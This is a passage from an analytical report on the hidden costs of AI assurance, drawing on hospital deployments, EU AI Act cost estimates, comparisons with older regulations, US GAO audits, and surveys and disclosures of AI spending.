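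The bill also leaves out the work of nurses and IT staff who wrote and repeatedly revised the prompts. During testing, for example, the model sometimes made up an average body temperature. The team eventually stopped using it for vital signs and had the software display the recorded values instead. The savings are also uncertain because the hospitals had only one month of data from before the launch.

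### Launching a scribe for 2,400 clinicians

In *Paying for clinical AI*, Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026) argue that hospitals pay more for AI than the vendor bills them. One of their examples is Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which had a ten-person team to support an ambient scribe for more than 2,400 clinicians.

*Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) lists the team's ten members, including a project manager, two analysts, a trainer and three support staff, but not the hours they worked. If all ten had worked full time from January to March 2025, they would have worked about 5,200 hours, or just over two hours for each clinician with access. The real figure is probably lower, because clinicians needed less help than Vanderbilt expected. They submitted 34 help-desk tickets, and a total of 25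 people attended the 15 live training sessions. This team planned and promoted the launch, so its size is a poor guide to the cost of upkeep in later years.

Vanderbilt also offset about 40% of the total cost by cancelling contracts for remote scribes and relying less on in-person ones. It bought a licence for everyone, which spared staff from deciding who should have access, but only about half of the clinicians had used the AI scribe by the end of March. A hospital that buys fewer licences has to pay someone to keep track of them.

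Hospitals can avoid some vendor fees by running models on their own servers. Natarajan and colleagues cite one case in which the servers cost more than $200,000 and salaries exceeded $100,000 a year. A hospital may also get a lower bill by giving the vendor the right to use clinical records commercially, but its accounts may not show the value of that right.

### How UW Health caught a fall in accuracy

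UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, found a serious fault while preparing a randomised trial of an ambient scribe. The preparatory phase ran for about 15 weeks from June 2024 and covered 20 clinicians and 8,527 visits (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025, *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*).

Before the team introduced the AI scribe, the template for clinic notes automatically listed every diagnosis the clinician had entered during the visit. The list reminded clinicians to write the text that justifies the diagnosis codes. When the team introduced the scribe, it simplified the template and left out the list, intending to use the AI's summary instead. Average diagnostic coding accuracy then fell from 79% to 35%. Some notes mentioned diagnoses that had not been coded. Other visits had codes that were too general, or codes that the note did not support, which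 can lead an insurer to reject a claim.

Staff found the problem by manually reviewing 797 visits. The team put an automatically updated list of diagnoses back into the template, trained the clinicians and changed the instructions for new users. Accuracy recovered to 80%.

The automated drift test gave a much weaker signal. It tracked how often clinicians used the scribe, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked outside normal hours, none of which directly measured coding accuracy. In the four weeks when the problem surfaced, use of the scribe fell by 6.8 percentage points and time spent on notes rose by about 26 minutes per eight-hour day, but the confidence intervals for the changes in all three measures included zero, so the changes could have been due to chance.

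The professional coders logged 598 hours of manual review, which would cost about $24,000 at the $40 hourly rate used in the earlier examples. They could not have kept up with the trial's 66 clinicians, so the team built a model judge using GPT-4o. Its compliance scores correlated closely with the coders' scores (0.97), but for the ten most common diagnoses it found only about 66% of the codes that the coders had assigned. It was therefore better at tracking the general level of compliance than at checking individual notes.

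The clinicians had about 550 visits a week. If "accuracy" means the share of visits with correct codes, a fall of 44 points adds roughly 240 miscoded visits a week, or 12,600 a year. If nobody would otherwise have noticed the problem for a year, the hospital's $24,000 review would have paid for itself by saving about $2 per miscoded visit prevented. If rejected claims would have exposed the problem within four weeks anyway, the review prevented fewer than 1,000 miscoded visits and would have had to save about $25 on each.

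Afshar and colleagues attribute the fault to the template, not the AI. But the hospital changed the template because it was introducing the scribe, so the scribe's lifecycle cost should include finding and repairing the fault.

### Routine checks at Mayo Clinic and Stanford

Mayo Clinic runs 17 radiology algorithms that it developed itself, and together they process scans more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of checking. Software emails IT staff when a run fails or uses too much memory. Each week, the team checks how often the algorithms ran and whether the images have changed. Once a year, it reviews each algorithm using feedback from users.

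Some faults were outside the algorithms. Weekly runs of two algorithms dropped to zero because scans no longer reached them. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to the scans, and the team updated the rules that sent them to the algorithm. In the other, the hospital's technical systems had changed, and the team retired the algorithm because another model could already do the job.

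An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed on scans from a new type of CT scanner. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround time rose from 19 minutes to 44. Daily and weekly checks had not explained the failures, each of which had looked like a separate case. In the annual review, the team analysed a larger set together and found that the failures came from very large images and thin slices. It then stopped sending those to the algorithm.

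Cook and colleagues don't report the hours or cost of this monitoring, but they do report how often the algorithms run, which can greatly affect the cost per use. One algorithm, which measures body composition, runs 8,158 times a week, while another runs three times. If an annual review took 20 hours for each, it would add less than a fifth of a second of staff time to each run of the first and almost eight minutes to each run of the second.

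Hanna and colleagues describe the monitoring of four predictive models. Wang and Wang cite this work, along with Mayo's, to support giving each system both a technical and an operational owner.

Stanford staff spent 115 hours auditing two models that help identify patients for conversations about end-of-life care, or about 58 hours per model. They checked whether the predictions were reliable and fair to different groups. At that rate, a hospital with 17 models would need almost 980 staff hours to audit each one annually, roughly half a full-time job. Repeat audits might take less time because staff could reuse some of the work.

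The Stanford audit took eight to ten months, although its 115 hours of work equal only about three weeks of full-time work. After seeing the results, clinicians most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as barriers to regular audits. A hospital with those problems may not get results sooner by paying for more hours.

### Monitoring that nobody owns

Mayo and UW Health may do more monitoring than most hospitals. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* and found no examples of well-resourced, structured plans for maintaining AI. They use "responsibility vacuum" to mean that several professions help to introduce a system, but nobody takes charge of its upkeep. One computer scientist said that monitoring was not a machine-learning researcher's job and that hospital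 IT teams were already overwhelmed by old software. Another interviewee was wary of leaving the job to doctors.

One interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Staff found out only because a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The interviewee did not say that the system used AI, but any AI model that relied on those results would have received the same wrong data.

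The interviews can't show how many hospitals have this problem, because the sample was small and came partly from personal contacts. Mayo's history does fit the pattern, since its team began work in 2019 but only started monitoring seriously in spring 2024. Hospitals can also have a good reason for not monitoring yet. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and colleagues, 2025), ten of the people interviewed were not monitoring AI, because many of their projects were still in early validation.

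A 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues examined US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval documents for 692 AI healthcare devices and found that 9% included a prospective study for surveillance after release. Dolin and colleagues cite this finding as showing that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for such surveillance. A hospital may monitor a device whose documents include no such study, so the figure doesn't show that the other 91% go unmonitored.

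### What economic studies leave out

Health services use economic evaluations to decide whether a new technology is worth its cost. Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues (2026) found in *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence* that only 28% of evaluations of medical AI included implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs. Most of the evaluations (117 in total, according to Wang and Wang) nevertheless concluded that the AI saved money or was cost-effective.

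El Arab and Al Moosa (2025), in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion from 19 studies. All counted direct medical costs, such as tests and treatment, but only four included indirect costs. In health economics, indirect costs often mean patients' lost working time, so the other 15 studies may still have counted monitoring. Many studies gave too little information about infrastructure, and El Arab and Al Moosa warn that the reported benefits may be overstated.

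*Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports that a 2025 evaluation of eye screening for American children put the cost of acquiring the system at $10,000 per site, IT integration at $3,000 and ongoing support at $10,000. A study that counted only acquisition would leave out more than half of the $23,000 total. If the support cost recurred every year, the five-year total would be $63,000, and acquisition would be less than a sixth of it.

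Including upkeep doesn't always change the conclusion. By Chen and colleagues' lowest estimate, the value of the time saved in the Taiwanese hospitals exceeded the AI bill by at least $2,300 every month. The system would still be worth its cost if upkeep added $2,000 a month, but not if it added $3,000.

### Withdrawing a system

Wang and Wang found only one direct account of a hospital permanently withdrawing an operational AI system. A government hospital in Southeast Asia launched an information chatbot in December 2023 and closed it in February 2025. Departments updated the chatbot's content on top of their normal work, and the hospital needed licences, secure hosting and support staff. Few people used the chatbot, and it overlapped with other systems. After a cost-benefit review, the innovation team recommended closing it and moving to those systems, and management agreed. Wang and Wang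 don't say how much the closure cost.

They also cite a survey of NHS staff in the UK after an AI tool for chest X-rays was removed. The staff who responded reported a logistical burden, but they were only 21.4% of those invited, so their experience may not be typical.

The cost of withdrawal depends heavily on what replaces the system. Mayo already had another model when it retired its algorithm, and the shutdown freed computing capacity. If a hospital had to train 500 people on a new tool for half an hour each, it would use 250 hours of staff time, worth $10,000 at $40 an hour. It might also have to export data, keep old records and maintain a fallback during the change. Wang and Wang recommend that contracts and pilot plans assign these tasks and include a budget for the transition. Natarajan and colleagues suggest designing workflows so that a hospital can replace one tool without rebuilding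 everything around it. That may cost more at the start, but it makes it easier to leave a vendor that raises its prices.

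## How much does regulation add, and how accurate were the forecasts?

A 2021 study for the European Commission implied that the EU's AI Act would cost businesses about €2.4 billion over five years. A think tank used the same study to arrive at €31 billion. Nobody can check either figure against actual spending yet, because the EU has postponed the Act's main duties until December 2027. Under each of two older laws, one on data protection and one on financial controls, many companies' early spending was well above an early forecast.

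### How regulators estimate the cost

European governments commonly use the Standard Cost Model, which originated in the Netherlands. An analyst lists the duties a law creates, estimates the hours and outside fees each duty requires, subtracts the work companies would do without the law, and multiplies the result by the number of companies or products covered.

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, applied this method to the Commission's plans. They assumed an imaginary AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, used the German government's standard times for activities such as meetings and form-filling, and valued staff time at €32 an hour. The table gives the yearly cost for one system before any subtraction.

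| Requirement | Value of hours | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 | | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| Total | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Industry participants told the team that the hourly rate of €32 was too low, but the team kept it as an EU average. Doubling the rate would raise the total to about €53,000, because the rate also determines the cost of the extra staff.

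The study leaves out external legal advice and the income a company loses while it waits for certification. Its five requirements come from a 2020 Commission white paper, so the table has no separate line for two duties in the final Act, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

### Subtracting what companies would do anyway

Renda and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, how much of this work companies already did. They assumed that existing practice could cover at most 50% of the cost, gave the IT sector the full 50%, and gave sectors that used less data a smaller share. This reduced the estimated cost for 2020 by an average of about 9%. They then assumed that the other sectors would catch up, which raised the average reduction to 36% by 2025 and lowered the yearly cost per system to €18,629.

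The team then multiplied by the number of systems, which it estimated by dividing each of two forecasts of EU spending on AI in 2025, €66 billion and €32 billion, by €170,000.

| Estimated EU cost in 2025 | High market forecast | Low market forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, nothing subtracted | €11.4 billion | €5.5 billion |
| All AI systems, normal practice subtracted | €7.3 billion | €3.5 billion |
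| 10% of AI systems, normal practice subtracted | €0.73 billion | €0.35 billion |

All six figures start from the same €29,277, but the highest is 33 times the lowest. If the reduction had stayed at 9%, the €7.3 billion would be €10.4 billion. If existing practice could cover up to 75% of the cost instead of 50%, it would be about €5.2 billion. The share of systems that the law covers matters even more. The 10% used for that share was also an assumption, because legislators had not yet settled which uses would count as high-risk.

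### Why the Commission's figures were lower

The European Commission's impact assessment took its costs from the study but counted fewer of them. It left out the costs of robustness and accuracy for companies that follow normal business practice, since they have to make sure their product works anyway, and listed human oversight separately as a cost to the organisation using the system. That left about €10,000 per system for the supplier, or €6,000 to €7,000 after subtracting normal practice. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, and estimated a total cost of €100 million to €500 million in 2025, plus around €100 million for outside checks.

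These exclusions are reasonable when estimating what a law adds, but they remove much of the cost of assurance. A company that already tests its system thoroughly still pays for the tests. A deployer that used the Commission's figure as its assurance budget would set aside no money for testing or oversight.

The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost each organisation using an AI system €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or about a tenth of a full-time job. Twenty organisations using the same system would together spend €100,000 to €160,000 a year, many times the supplier's cost. A tenth of a job may also be too little. It is roughly 200 hours a year, and staff reviewing flagged answers in the monitoring section's chatbot example would work that many hours in 15 days.

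### The cost of a quality management system

The Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. The study's estimates come from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who made them for a company with 100 employees and one product. Six of the 11 people who gave feedback at a workshop considered his figures the most realistic.

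| | Company without a system | Company upgrading its system |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost, including approval of one product | €193,000 to €330,050 | €117,750 to €174,800 |
| Yearly cost | €71,400 | €71,400 |

The yearly cost includes €62,400 for one full-time employee and €9,000 for an audit. Renda and colleagues say that a company with an existing system would already be doing the employee's work. By that reasoning, such a company's added yearly cost is closer to €9,000, but the study's table lists the full amount.

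The Commission's totals exclude the cost of setting up such a system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought including it would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI already have such a system. For a start-up without one, even the lowest estimate of this cost is more than the €170,000 it would spend developing the product. If the company makes more products, it could spread most of the cost over them too.

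### The dispute over €31 billion

The larger forecast came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Its report *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the research institute that led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment. The study's highest totals for 2021 to 2025 support this, since they add up to €31.3 billion before any deductions.

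CEPS objected that most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems and that companies already do part of the work. With both adjustments, the study's figures for the five years add up to €2.4 billion, about a thirteenth of Mueller's total.

Mueller also classed whole sectors, including education and health, as high-risk. Together, the sectors classed this way made up about 35% of the economy. CEPS pointed out that the Act covers only particular uses within them, such as software that assesses students. Even if 35% of all AI systems were high-risk, the cost in 2025 would be about €2.5 billion after subtracting the cost of normal practice, compared with the €11.4 billion that Mueller's total implies for that year.

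CEPS's objection to Mueller's figure for smaller companies is weaker. Mueller says in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a typical small or mid-sized enterprise with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS replied that its numbers were different, but the study gives €401,450 as the highest first-year cost for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system. Mueller's use of "typical" is still a problem, because many smaller companies have far fewer than 100 employees, and the study's range for a company with 50 is €216,000 to €319,000.

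Mueller defended his estimate by saying it accounted for quality management systems. The €400,000 figure is consistent with that, but the €31 billion figure matches a calculation that leaves those systems out. Haataja and Bryson (2021) add in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* that the Commission interpreted some of the study's figures differently, so readers have to treat the two documents as separate sources. They say the Center for Data Innovation missed this.

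### What the Act requires, and from when

For high-risk systems, the Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Duty | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Testing | The provider tests the system before release, against measures and thresholds it has set in advance |
| Human oversight | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee and stop it, and the deployer assigns trained staff to do so |
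| Post-market monitoring | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life |
| Incident reports | The provider reports a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the gravest cases |

The Act doesn't specify how many answers a provider has to check, so the cost of monitoring could vary widely. A weekly accuracy check like the one in the section on monitoring would cost about $100,000 a year, several times the study's estimate for all five requirements.

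An amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit decisions, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has a starting date of 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The postponed duties include human oversight, automatic logging and quality management, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

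The 2021 study assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, so the whole forecast period passed before the high-risk duties applied. Some companies have spent money preparing, but their spending won't show what full compliance costs.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describes the burden so far as "heavier than expected" and attributes this to the late arrival of technical standards and of national bodies to assess systems. It doesn't estimate the extra cost, but it narrows the definition of a "safety component", which should reduce the number of systems that count as high-risk and therefore the total cost.

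When the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it expected simpler technical documentation for smaller companies to save at least €225 million a year, as Eunews (2025) reported. That saving is hard to reconcile with the 2021 figures. At €4,390 per system, documents and records for the roughly 39,000 high-risk systems in the study's high forecast would cost €171 million a year, before subtracting the cost of normal practice. A saving for some companies can't exceed the cost for all of them, so the Commission must have assumed more systems, a higher cost for each, or a wider range of work.

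The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger estimate of savings, up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers changes to the rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity as well as AI.

### An estimate from California

In California, too, the estimate depended heavily on how many businesses the rules covered. The state's privacy agency first expected its draft rules on automated decisions to cost businesses $834 million in the first year. In 2025 it narrowed the rules and cut the estimate to $143 million. It expected the new draft to exclude about 90% of the businesses that the first one covered. Businesses that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply, so this forecast can't be compared with actual costs yet either.

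### Forecasts and outcomes for older laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. Christensen and colleagues (2013), cited by Renda and colleagues, forecast that it would cost the average small or mid-sized company €3,000 to €7,200 a year. In a 2019 survey of small businesses, 51% had spent between €1,000 and €50,000 on compliance, and 18% had spent more.

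Part of the gap is expected, because these surveys mostly measured the initial work, while the forecast was for a typical year. The surveys' results also differ. In one from 2020, 74% of small and mid-sized companies had spent more than $100,000, while one from 2018 found that nine out of ten had spent €5,000. Even after a law takes effect, estimates of its cost depend on which companies answer and what they count.

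The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, has a longer record. Section 404 requires listed companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures that keep their financial reports accurate. Many must also have an auditor check those controls. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that the companies' own assessments would cost an average of $91,000 a year. The estimate did not include the auditor's check.

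Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies about the first year and found an average cost of $4.36 million.

| First-year cost of Section 404 | Average |
|---|---|
| The company's own staff | $1.34 million |
| Consultants, software and other outside costs | $1.72 million |
| Auditor's fee for checking the controls | $1.30 million |

The auditor's fee, which the SEC's estimate left out, was less than a third of the total. Without it, the average was $3.06 million, or 34 times the SEC's estimate. That ratio overstates the error because the surveyed companies, with average revenue of about $5 billion, were much larger than the average listed company.

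In 2007 regulators let auditors concentrate on the controls most likely to fail. The average cost then fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, according to a 2009 SEC study. Companies had also gained experience, so the reform may not account for the whole drop.

GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in 2025 that companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption from the auditor's check. This is a better measure of what the rule adds than a survey of total spending, because it compares each company with itself a year earlier. However, it covers only audit fees, not the time of the company's own staff.

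The size of the SEC's error is a poor guide to how far off the AI Act estimates might be. Section 404 applies to a whole company and the AI Act mostly to individual systems, so their costs grow in different ways. Auditing was also an established profession in 2003, while the bodies that will assess AI systems are still being set up, which could make the AI Act's first years more expensive. The SEC's error is still a reason to examine what an estimate omits. The SEC left out the auditor's check, and the European Commission left out new quality management systems and did not include human oversight in its total.

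The later fall in costs may not fully carry over to AI systems either. A company can keep much the same financial controls from year to year, but it has to requalify an AI system each time the model changes, even if its staff get faster at the paperwork.

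## Do organisations budget too little for assurance?

There is little evidence on whether organisations spend enough on assurance, and some don't record what it costs them. According to McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence*, 93% of the organisations that answered its survey had exceeded their AI budgets, but the article is about the cost of using models, so it doesn't show that they spent too little on assurance.

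### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that organisations budget too little for assurance has three possible meanings, and each can be true when the others are false.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| AI projects cost more than planned | Budgets set in advance, compared with final spending on the same work | A large bill with no earlier budget |
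| Organisations don't record assurance costs | Checks that staff carried out but that appear in no account or timesheet | The lack of a published figure |
| Organisations spend less on assurance than they need to | The price of extra checks, compared with the losses they would prevent | A small budget, or a single failure |

Whether an AI project stays within its total budget doesn't show whether it spent enough on assurance. Suppose a benefits office budgets $400,000 for a chatbot, including $50,000 for checking answers. The checking costs $50,000 as planned, but use of the chatbot grows and the token bill rises by $150,000. The project is 37.5% over budget, but the office has a record of its assurance cost and may have spent the right amount. A second office keeps to its $400,000 because caseworkers check answers between calls and don't log the time. It has no record of its assurance cost,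 and its caseworkers may or may not be checking enough.

An organisation spends too little on assurance if another $1,000 of testing or monitoring would prevent more than $1,000 of losses, including losses to users.

### Audits of US government agencies

In report GAO-26-107859, published in April 2026, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the 13 to cover different technologies, contract types and stages, so the findings don't generalise to all federal AI.

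Officials at these agencies and the Department of Commerce told GAO that AI costs were hard to understand. Army officials working on Project Linchpin, which is building shared AI infrastructure, said government buyers often underestimate the overall cost because they count only model training and overlook the infrastructure needed later, such as cloud services and computing power. Monitoring uses some of that infrastructure, but the remark doesn't show that buyers also overlook the staff who test and review. It is also an opinion about other buyers, and GAO did not compare those buyers' budgets with their spending.

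Another Army team spotted the high cost of targeting software for a new combat vehicle before it signed anything, and the Army rejected the offer. The proposals included licences at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total.

GAO's most direct finding about assurance concerns a team at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) that wanted to use generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. The team used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, but this limited the terms it could add, so it could not require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features. GAO doesn't report that the team also lacked money for testing, though more money might still have helped if FEMA could have paid someone else to do the tests.

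A second FEMA team had a model that assessed building damage from aerial images. The team found that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling and told the vendor, but did not document the problem for other FEMA staff using the same contract. Those staff could therefore have had to repeat the work of finding it. FEMA had retired both systems by February 2026.

Budgeting for Maven, a military programme that searches imagery for potential targets, improved over time. The Department of Defense first funded it without well-defined requirements, and officials found that they couldn't hold vendors to account. They later used the programme's costs from several years of purchases to produce a comprehensive estimate that includes keeping the system running. They also began to add performance requirements to new contracts. Maven shows that an organisation can learn to budget for the later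 years. However, GAO doesn't give the estimate or the share of it that pays for testing, so its account doesn't show how much earlier budgets left out.

All five agencies also reported a shortage of experts such as data scientists. Officials on a cybersecurity project said the shortage had delayed their work. Such shortages can limit assurance even when there is money for it.

*Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), GAO's account to Congress, reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 40 uses of AI in 2023 and 229 in 2024. Yet for the 2026 fiscal year the department requested about $7.3 billion for IT, roughly 4% less than the year before, and planned to cut the equivalent of 931 full-time posts. Officials reported trouble finding money, technical resources and skilled staff for generative AI.

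These figures are only indirect evidence of pressure on assurance. Stanford's audit took 58 hours per model. At that rate, auditing all 229 uses once a year would take about 13,300 hours, or seven full-time staff, and a department with a $7.3 billion IT budget could presumably afford them. The department may have more trouble working out what to audit, because GAO found that its list of AI uses lacked required information or contained errors. As of September 2025, the department had not acted on the recommendation to correct the list.

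In its 2026 report, GAO recommended that four agencies systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, and all four agreed. None of its four recommendations was to spend more on assurance. Evaluation also saved money in some of the purchases. Before production, VA dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. GSA tests leading models partly to decide whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices.

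### Do AI projects cost more than planned?

Company surveys provide more evidence of overruns than the audits do. McKinsey attributes the problem mainly to unpredictable use, since the tokens an agent needs for the same task can vary up to 30-fold. The 93% is the share of respondents that overspent by any amount, so a company that went 2% over budget counts the same as one that spent double its budget.

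Mavvrik's *2025 State of AI Cost Governance* (2025) surveyed 372 companies. CFO Dive reported that 56% of them missed their forecasts by 11% to 25%, and 24% missed them by more than 50%. These figures may include companies that spent less than they forecast as well as those that overspent. Mavvrik sells software for managing AI costs.

Mavvrik's *AI Bill Shock Hits the Boardroom* (2026) announced the next edition, in which only 11% of organisations could forecast AI costs to within 10%, down from 15%. CIO Dive gives the new sample as 396 organisations. With samples of this size, the four-percentage-point fall could be due to chance.

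The 2026 survey also found that an unexpected AI cost had changed a business decision at 62% of organisations. According to Mavvrik's headline, 40% of companies had escalated surprise costs to the board. CFO Dive reports this as 40% of the 62%, which would be about 98 of the 396 organisations instead of 158. The headline also says that one in four companies cancelled an AI programme, but in the text that share covers companies that had delayed or cancelled one.

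*ITPro*, a technology news site, made a similar change when reporting a survey by Cloudera, a data software company. *AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 89% of organisations had scaled back or had to redesign their AI plans because of token costs. *ITPro*'s headline mentions only scaling back. A company that switched to a cheaper model may have redesigned its plan without scaling it back.

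A project can go over budget without any change in how people use it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 5. Its introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens was due to rise to $3 and $15 from 1 September 2026. A deployer that had budgeted at the introductory price would then pay 50% more for the same work.

Large companies, then, probably often spend more on AI than they planned, just as companies' early spending on Sarbanes-Oxley exceeded the official forecast. The evidence mostly concerns computing. Mavvrik's 2026 survey covered cloud services, graphics processors, language models, agents, developer tools and private infrastructure, but had no category for testing or human review. Overruns could still affect assurance indirectly. Mavvrik interprets its results as showing that a third of the organisations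 had imposed emergency spending freezes. A freeze that covers contractors could stop a planned red-teaming exercise, though the published results don't show whether this happened.

### Do organisations record what assurance costs?

Some organisations don't know how much they spend on AI in total, so they are unlikely to know how much of it goes on assurance. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. About 11% did not know what their own function, such as finance or marketing, had spent on AI in 2025, though the finance department may have had a record they hadn't seen.

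In their work with clients, McKinsey's consultants have found that 20% to 30% of AI spending is often unaccounted for because different teams buy from different vendors. In Mavvrik's 2025 survey, only 35% of companies tracked the cost of AI on their own servers, and about half tracked the fees they paid to use language models.

Even a complete record of AI spending may not list assurance separately. Harness' *State of AI in FinOps* (2026), a software vendor's survey, asked 700 engineering leaders and practitioners in five countries where organisations attribute AI spending and who is responsible for it. A company that charges half its AI bill to customer service, for instance, could answer both questions fully without knowing how much of that half paid for tests.

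The chatbot in the section on monitoring is an example of this. If the same vendor supplies both the model that answers ($365,000 a year) and the model judge ($73,000), the deployer may receive a single bill for $438,000. The judge accounts for a sixth of that bill, but nobody will see this unless the team labels its requests by purpose. The $199,000 of human review doesn't appear on the bill.

Human work is harder to trace because several departments share it. *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (Slater-Robins, 2026) reports that approvals, testing, audit trails and human review involve IT, security, legal, risk and data teams. One of the two industry analysts interviewed for the article says that in many companies the biggest cost has come from adding controls to systems already in use, but neither analyst gives a figure. Slater-Robins also thinks tokens and licences probably cost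 more than governance.

Surveys that ask about practices have the same gap. KPMG found that 70% of enterprises use real-time dashboards to assess performance and 49% have defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide alone. Building those dashboards and responding to them takes staff time, which the results don't include. The share of leaders who require a cost review before approving a project rose from 61% to 74% in one quarter, but such a review could cover assurance costs or only the expected token bill.

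The second claim is therefore well supported for individual organisations and for published research. The hospital studies, for example, put a value on staff time for only one of 12 deployments. No survey described here counts the organisations that fail to record assurance, and an organisation may keep good records without publishing them.

### What companies and AI developers disclose

Just Capital's *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern Among American Public* describes an August 2026 review of what 1,002 of the largest US companies disclose about AI. Just Capital, which rates companies on public priorities, looked for disclosures in nine areas, such as board oversight, human oversight and prevention of harm. Nearly half the companies (498) disclosed nothing in any of them, and 14% committed to human oversight. Spending was not one of the nine areas, so the review can't show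 how many companies publish a figure for assurance.

Just Capital reported that leading AI developers and users had not publicly disclosed what they spent on safety. Anthropic's safety spending is hard to work out from the figures published since then. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and with a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty doesn't set a safety budget. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

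R&D World puts Anthropic's spending on research and development at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's planned investment in embedded evaluation, at least $200 million a year on average, is about 1% of its research and development spending at that rate. The 1% excludes the company's own safety researchers, its red-teaming and the computing for its classifiers, so it is not the full share that Anthropic spends on safety.

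Other estimates count staff. Olson's (2026) opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, uses a rough staffing estimate to argue that investment in safety roles looks negligible next to spending on making models more powerful. A headcount leaves out computing, outside contractors, and engineers who do safety work as part of another job.

A developer that wanted to publish a useful figure for its safety spending would first have to decide what counts. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer but is also part of building a product that businesses will buy. Classifiers that screen live conversations could count as a safety cost or as a cost of running the service. Two developers could therefore do identical work and report very different amounts. Neither amount would include the deployer's costs, such as checking that a chatbot gives correct advice about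 benefits.

### Do organisations spend less than they need to?

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* asked separately about investment in "responsible AI", which covers strategy and policy as well as assurance. It surveyed people working on AI governance, risk or investment decisions at about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Organisations that invested $25 million or more had more mature practices and were far more likely to report that AI had raised their operating profit by over 5%.

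McKinsey concludes that such investment helps companies get value from AI. The survey shows an association, which could have other causes. A company that spent 5% of its AI budget on responsible AI would need an AI budget of $500 million to reach the $25 million threshold. Companies with budgets that large may get more from AI because they have better data and more engineers. Companies that have already profited from AI also have more money to spend on governing it.

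Other results from the survey point more directly to a shortfall. Respondents named a lack of resources and budget as the second-largest barrier to responsible AI, after gaps in knowledge and training. For almost every type of risk, fewer organisations were acting to reduce it than considered it relevant. But some of these respondents run the programmes that would receive the extra money, and a relevant risk may still be too small to justify the cost of reducing it. Only about 8% of organisations, roughly 40 of the 500, reported an AI incident, so McKinsey's finding that confidence in incident response has fallen rests on few cases.

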